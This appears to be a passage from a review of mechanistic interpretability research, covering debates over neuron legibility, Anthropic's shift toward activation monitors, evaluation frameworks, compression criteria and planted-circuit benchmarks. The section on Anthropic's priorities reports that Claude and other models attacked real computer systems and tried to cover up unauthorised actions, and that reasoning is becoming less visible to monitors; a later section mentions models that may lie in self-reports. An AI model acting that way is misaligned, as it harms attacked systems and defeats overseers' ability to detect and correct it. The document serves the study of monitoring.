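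The group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold:

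| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 8% figure also left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by a standard statistical method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token.

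These numbers are consistent with Cammarata's main claim, because a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear meaning, but they make "clean" a less helpful description. Preserving all of a model's predictions is also harder than explaining one behaviour, which may involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. That finding supports the return to neurons. The group's next study will test the 90% figure directly by labelling neurons.

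### Conflicts and divisions of labour

Gao and the DeepMind team disagree less than their titles suggest about who should do what. The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works. Commenters on Gao's essay were glad to see OpenAI and DeepMind taking complementary approaches. Gao's list of promising ambitious work includes parameter decomposition and Anthropic's circuit tracing, though he thinks circuit tracing gives up some rigour to study larger models.

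Gao and DeepMind's researchers disagree about what counts as progress. The DeepMind researchers want to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, and they distrust findings from tiny models because these may reflect quirks that won't appear in larger ones. Gao would judge an explanation by whether it can replace part of the model, and he thinks small models are the right place to learn how to produce such explanations. He could therefore count an account of how a small model closes quotation marks as a major success even if they saw no value in it.

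The dispute over neurons is empirical. If Cammarata is right that ordinary models are already legible, researchers have little reason to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on sparse ones. Gao's essay gives no figure for sparse models comparable to Cammarata's 90%, but researchers could produce one by having the same raters blindly judge neurons from both kinds of model.

Parameter decomposition and the study of neurons may be compatible, and Goodfire is pursuing both. A component can read from and write to any direction, so it may coincide with one neuron or involve hundreds. If most components in a language model match single neurons, the two methods will support each other; otherwise, researchers will have to find out which way of dividing the model better predicts the effect of removing a part.

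### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had done more than any other to develop the ambitious programme. For years it had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

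One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods like the one DeepMind used in the shutdown case will miss more as this continues, so Anthropic wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations.

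The other main reason is the growing number of incidents to explain. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability. The team has worked hard on Anthropic's investigations of the cybersecurity incidents. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's future behaviour.

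The need for white-box monitoring does not show that current tools can provide it. In studies that compared these tools with ordinary questioning, they often added little. But in most of those studies the black-box investigator had a transcript or a model that could answer questions informatively, an advantage Anthropic expects to shrink. Anthropic's case would be stronger if its monitors caught misbehaviour that left no trace in the written reasoning, in examples where investigators could confirm the misbehaviour some other way.

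Anthropic continues part of the older agenda as basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from their training. This research aims at more than quick fixes, and some of it may yet help with complete explanations. But neither Anthropic's team nor DeepMind's now aims mainly for a complete account of a neural network.

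## Proposals for common standards, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026, each rival programme had its own measure of success, so nobody could easily compare a sparse transformer's circuit with a set of weight components or an activation monitor. To form a single research programme in Lakatos's sense, researchers would need to agree on a core claim about what networks contain, how to divide a network into parts, how to test an explanation, and what explanations are for.

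In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues found most of this missing. They had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and they didn't know whether superposition is a fact about networks or just a useful way of thinking about them. Mathematical theories of causality had not identified the right units to intervene on. Theories of why networks generalise either had no connection to interpretability methods or had produced nothing that researchers in the field could easily use.

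The review divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. According to the review, researchers commonly skip the last step and present hypotheses as conclusions. Most of the later proposals concern testing, probably because people can agree on how to test a claim about a part without agreeing on what the parts are.

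### Five measurements of one circuit

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging every mechanistic claim on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Researchers currently judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, circuits by the behaviour they recover and steering vectors by the change they cause, although people use all three to steer models.

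The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, is a simple test case. They found it in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, so the next token should be C. A head in the first layer records the previous token at each position, so the position of C stores B as its previous token. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that stores B as its previous token and copies the token there, C, to the output.

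Suppose a researcher claims that these two heads produce the behaviour. The table applies the framework's formulas to invented results in which the full model gives the right token a probability of 0.80. Replacing both heads' outputs with reference values lowers that probability to 0.10.

| Dimension | What the researcher measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Gap between the effect an attribution method estimated and the real effect | Estimated drop 0.60, real drop 0.70: error 0.10 |
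| Completeness | Share of prompts on which replacing the heads has more than a minimum effect | 92 of 100 prompts: 92% |
| Stability | 1 − (variance of the effect ÷ its mean square) across equivalent prompts | Effects of 0.60 and 0.80: 0.98 |
| Causal validity: necessity | 1 − (score without the heads ÷ full score) | 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.88 |
| Causal validity: sufficiency | Score with only these heads working ÷ full score | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 |
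| Causal validity: specificity | Effect on this behaviour ÷ total effect on this and other behaviours | 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.78 |
| Human interpretability | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model when they have the explanation | 85% against 60%: 25 points |

Some of these numbers need careful interpretation. The completeness measure counts prompts, so if the minimum effect were 0.05, a component that lowered the probability only from 0.80 to 0.74 could still score 100%. The specificity score depends on how many other behaviours the researcher includes. With ten instead of two, each changing by 0.10, the score for the same circuit would fall to 0.41. People may also guess that a repeated sequence will continue, with or without an explanation, so it would be better to ask them what the model predicts after someone disables the first head.

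Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the search with different random seeds and settings, and comparing the circuit with random sets of the same number of components. They report that ablations support the induction circuit in small models and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones, but they don't score the circuit themselves. They write that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

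The paper calls its framework a starting point, and acknowledges that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. The framework also has no rule for choosing between a more complete explanation and a more stable one.

A larger problem is that a wrong explanation could meet the framework's requirements. In the networks that combine rearrangements of five cards, causal interventions supported an account that could not have been true. The framework would have required more measurements of that account, but it doesn't require researchers to propose a rival account and find an experiment that would distinguish the two.

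### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to make the rivals explicit. Its remedy for methods that find explanations even in random networks is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated uncertainty. A researcher first specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are candidates, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of a candidate e is then

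L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between the two answers.

For the induction circuit, the questions might be how replacing various heads changes the prediction. If each of the two layers has 12 heads, there are 144 candidate circuits with one head from each layer. Suppose the best pair has an average error of 0.04, two others have 0.05, and each figure is uncertain by 0.02. The researcher should report all three. If even the best pair had an error of 0.40, the researcher should conclude that no pair explains the behaviour.

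Several explanations can fit equally well for two common reasons, which call for different responses. Many different probes can fit the same limited data, so researchers should restrict the kinds of probe they allow. Circuits are often ambiguous because they have backup pathways, so researchers should ask more questions about them, usually through more targeted interventions. When some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that do so but cannot increase it.

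The proposal also requires comparison with alternative networks, which should suit the claim and need not be completely random. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained copy can show whether it depends on the later stages of training. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level, because the smallest possible p-value with that many is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

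A researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but has to disclose the choice. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. The main limitation is that random networks are easy to outperform. The mistaken accounts of the card networks would probably have outperformed them, since both accounts described single neurons correctly. Statistics can show that two explanations fit equally well only after someone has proposed both.

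### Simplicity and compression

The card networks are also the opening example in Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, which draws on the philosophy of science for criteria to choose between explanations. Jaburi had helped to write the third account of those networks. The two authors consider three criteria most important:

- Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data its authors didn't have when they wrote it.
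- Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves the balance between accuracy and complexity, log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

The last criterion penalises exceptions added to protect an explanation. For example, if it takes 20 bits to state that the induction account doesn't apply to numerals, that exception is worth adding only if it makes the observed data at least 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable.

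By these criteria, explanations from sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary. Some latents hardly affect the model's output, so they act as free parameters, and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. Circuits give better causal explanations, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have no general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee of a network's accuracy, because the method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. Their preference is reasonable for small networks, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger ones.

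They also want the field to agree on a measure of simplicity, and suggest compression as a basis. With Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, Ayonrinde had already tried replacing sparsity with description length in autoencoders. The difference matters because naming one latent takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. In this invented example, each active latent also needs 4 bits for its strength:

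| Dictionary size | Active latents | Bits to name them | Bits for strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5 | 5 × 10 | 5 × 4 | 70 |
| 1,048,576 | 4 | 4 × 20 | 4 × 4 | 96 |

The larger dictionary is sparser because fewer of its latents are active, but its description length is greater. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of sparsity prevented unwanted splitting of latents, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the explanation unique.

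Description length would not necessarily prevent absorption, though. With a simple code, naming only a latent for "short" takes fewer bits than naming both that latent and one for words starting with S, so a dictionary whose S latent misses "short" also scores better. A code based on the fact that "short" always starts with S could include the second latent without adding bits. The result therefore depends on the code, which researchers would also have to agree on.

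Compression also doesn't guarantee understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same two authors, gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They therefore also require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that its intermediate steps must match the network's, as well as its outputs.

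### Benchmarks with planted answers

Researchers can test a method on a network whose workings they already know without first agreeing on what makes an explanation good. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to build such networks. A programmer can write a simple algorithm and use a compiler to convert it into weights that carry it out exactly. Researchers can also train a network normally while requiring it to follow a chosen algorithm. To do this, they swap the activations assigned to one step of the algorithm between two inputs, and train the network to give the output the algorithm would give after the same swap.

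Scoring is then straightforward. Suppose the planted circuit has ten connections and a method reports twelve, nine of them correct. The method has found 90% of the circuit, and 75% of what it reported is right. No such score is possible for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its true circuit.

A compiled network contains only what the programmer put there, so a method can score well without handling backup heads or half-learned rules. Training a network to follow an algorithm gives a more natural result, but it may favour methods that find the algorithm with the same kind of swap used in training. In both cases the designer has already chosen the parts, so a benchmark whose answers are lists of attention heads can't show whether heads are the right units.

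Other benchmarks test ordinary models on standard tasks. Barez and colleagues list MIB, which scores circuits and causal variables; RAVEL, which tests whether a method can locate a given concept; SAEBench, which adds practical tasks to the usual autoencoder measures; and AxBench, which compares ways of steering a model. They note, citing AxBench, that plain prompting often controls behaviour better than white-box methods. These benchmarks are more realistic, but they have no complete answer key.

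Biologists study a few species, such as fruit flies, in great depth. Sharkey and colleagues would like interpretability researchers to do the same with open models that are cheap to run, have public training data, and come in several copies trained from different random seeds. Researchers have mostly used GPT-2 and small arithmetic networks, which meet only some of these conditions. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that too much work on toy models could lead researchers to favor methods that fail on the systems that matter for safety.

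### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues do not expect everyone to pursue the same goal. They describe six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones.

Developmental interpretability studies how abilities form during training. One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity that can differ between models with the same training loss. Researchers look for sudden changes in such measures and try to match them to new mechanisms. Induction heads, for example, appear abruptly, just as the model gets much better at using its context.

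"Interpretability across time" also studies training, but in order to predict and prevent bad behaviour. Its supporters want to know why such behaviour develops so that they can change the data or the training method, instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards.

Introspective interpretability trains a model to explain itself, because it may have access to information that outsiders can't easily recover. Some models trained this way have reported hidden objectives with high accuracy. But a model can also invent a plausible explanation, change its answer when the question is reworded, or lie. Barez and colleagues therefore say that self-reports cannot establish absence claims. They suggest checking reports by intervening on the model. For example, if a model reports that a fact determined its answer, changing its internal record of that fact should change the answer.

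Automated interpretability uses AI systems to find and label parts on a scale that people can't manage. A systematic error in the labelling model can then affect every label, so Barez and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample, perhaps 5%. Their comparison of the six is as follows:

| Orientation | Main measure of success | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
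| Pragmatic | Results on proxy tasks | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Faithful explanations that predict activations | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Signatures of change that match new mechanisms | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Match between self-reports and mechanisms | Medium | High | Low |
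| Automated | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" for ambitious work is a hope, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model to test it with.

### The case against a single standard

Some measures in the comparison don't fit the five dimensions. A forecast of how training will change a model has to be accurate, but the framework doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. A probe can also be a useful monitor without playing any causal role or being understandable to people, so requiring it to do well on all five dimensions would make developers reject it.

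Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge each division by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They also point out that finding a mechanism begins with a careful description of the behaviour, including edge cases and the ways it breaks down. The five-part framework represents a behaviour by a set of prompts, so two groups that choose different prompts for "deception" can follow the same protocol and still measure different things.

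Methods with different purposes can reasonably have different pass marks, but they all need controls. A monitor and a circuit both need comparison with a simple alternative, a test on new data and a statement of where the result applies. Researchers could adopt these rules without deciding whether a network is made of neurons, directions or weight components.

Agreeing on the units is riskier, as the effort spent on improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error suggests. A standard benchmark built around today's units could hold back better ones, because a method that divided networks differently would start with poor scores or none. Some early agreement is still useful, because without common units researchers would find it hard to build on one another's results. Sharkey and colleagues also note that research can progress even with confused concepts.

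### Which proposals lead to new predictions

Lakatos would ask whether these proposals help the field predict unexpected facts. Most are rules for judging claims, so they make no predictions about networks. The five-part framework can show that an explanation is fragile, but researchers could follow it faithfully and still only describe behaviour they already knew about. Planted circuits can't reveal new facts about networks either, since their designers already know how the circuits work.

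Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Lakatos when they define fruitfulness, but their definition is more lenient than his test. It counts predictions of new data of the same kind, such as more repeated sequences for the induction circuit. Lakatos wanted predictions that rival theories would not have made. The statistical proposal could help if researchers used a serious competing theory as the alternative, because a correct prediction would then be evidence for one theory and against the other.

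Compression implies a prediction that researchers could test now. If short descriptions capture what a network really does, then among explanations that fit the known data equally well, the shorter ones should better predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could check this on many small networks, provided they fixed the encoding used to measure length beforehand. If length were unrelated to predictive accuracy, they would have little reason to prefer compression to sparsity.

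The best candidates come from the study of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want general laws about networks, and compare cataloguing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved. With a law for when a mechanism will form, researchers could publish a forecast before training finished. Barez and colleagues cite two early results of this kind. In one study, activations measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned a model would be afterwards. In another, internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. Researchers could get both results from correlations alone, without understanding the mechanism. A forecast would count in favour of mechanistic interpretability only if it followed from an account of the mechanism and beat a forecast based on the loss curve and behavioural tests alone.
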